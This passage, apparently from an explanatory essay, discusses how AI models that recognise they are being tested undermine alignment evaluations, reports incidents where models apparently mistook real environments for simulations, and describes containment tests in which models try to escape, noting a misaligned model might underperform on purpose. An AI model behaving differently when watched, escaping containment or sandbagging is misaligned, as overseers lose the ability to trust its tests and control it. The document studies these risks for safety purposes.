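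thezvi's general complaint is that Anthropic concedes versions of these objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. Even so, thezvi accepts the rating of "low". Outside reviewers might have pressed the objections before publication. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked for comments.

### When a model recognises a test

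Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines assurance evaluations in a way that more testing cannot fix. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that a sound model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would usually recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 4.7%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the result.

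The reliability of alignment tests depends on how often a dangerous model would recognize that it is being tested. Developers can measure how often their existing models do, but those models may be much less motivated to look for signs of a test. Anthropic argues that this evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerous, which is the case the tests are meant to detect.

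Conversely, a model can mistake reality for a test. Anthropic suggests in its preliminary analysis that this happened in the July incidents. The prompts had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when the models met evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that preserved that belief. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning. To find out what the models had realised, it is rerunning them with small changes to the environment and inspecting their internal states. It now recommends safer test environments that are sealed and have explicit boundaries, but these could make tests easier for models to recognise, so making a test safer may also make it less informative.

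A model is less likely to treat a task as a test if the task comes from real work. OpenAI replays records of its staff's coding sessions to see how a new model would behave, and before a public release it reviews the alerts that the model set off during internal use. According to 卜, OpenAI also wants to track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. thezvi sees value in a pilot period of internal use, if the company monitors it properly. But during a pilot the model already has access to real systems, and a model that misbehaves only when it has a lot to gain may not do so then.

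Containment tests depend less on what the model believes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had their own models try to break out of the environments meant to hold them. A successful escape reveals a flaw that engineers can fix, whatever the model's motives were. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a misaligned model might not have tried its hardest.
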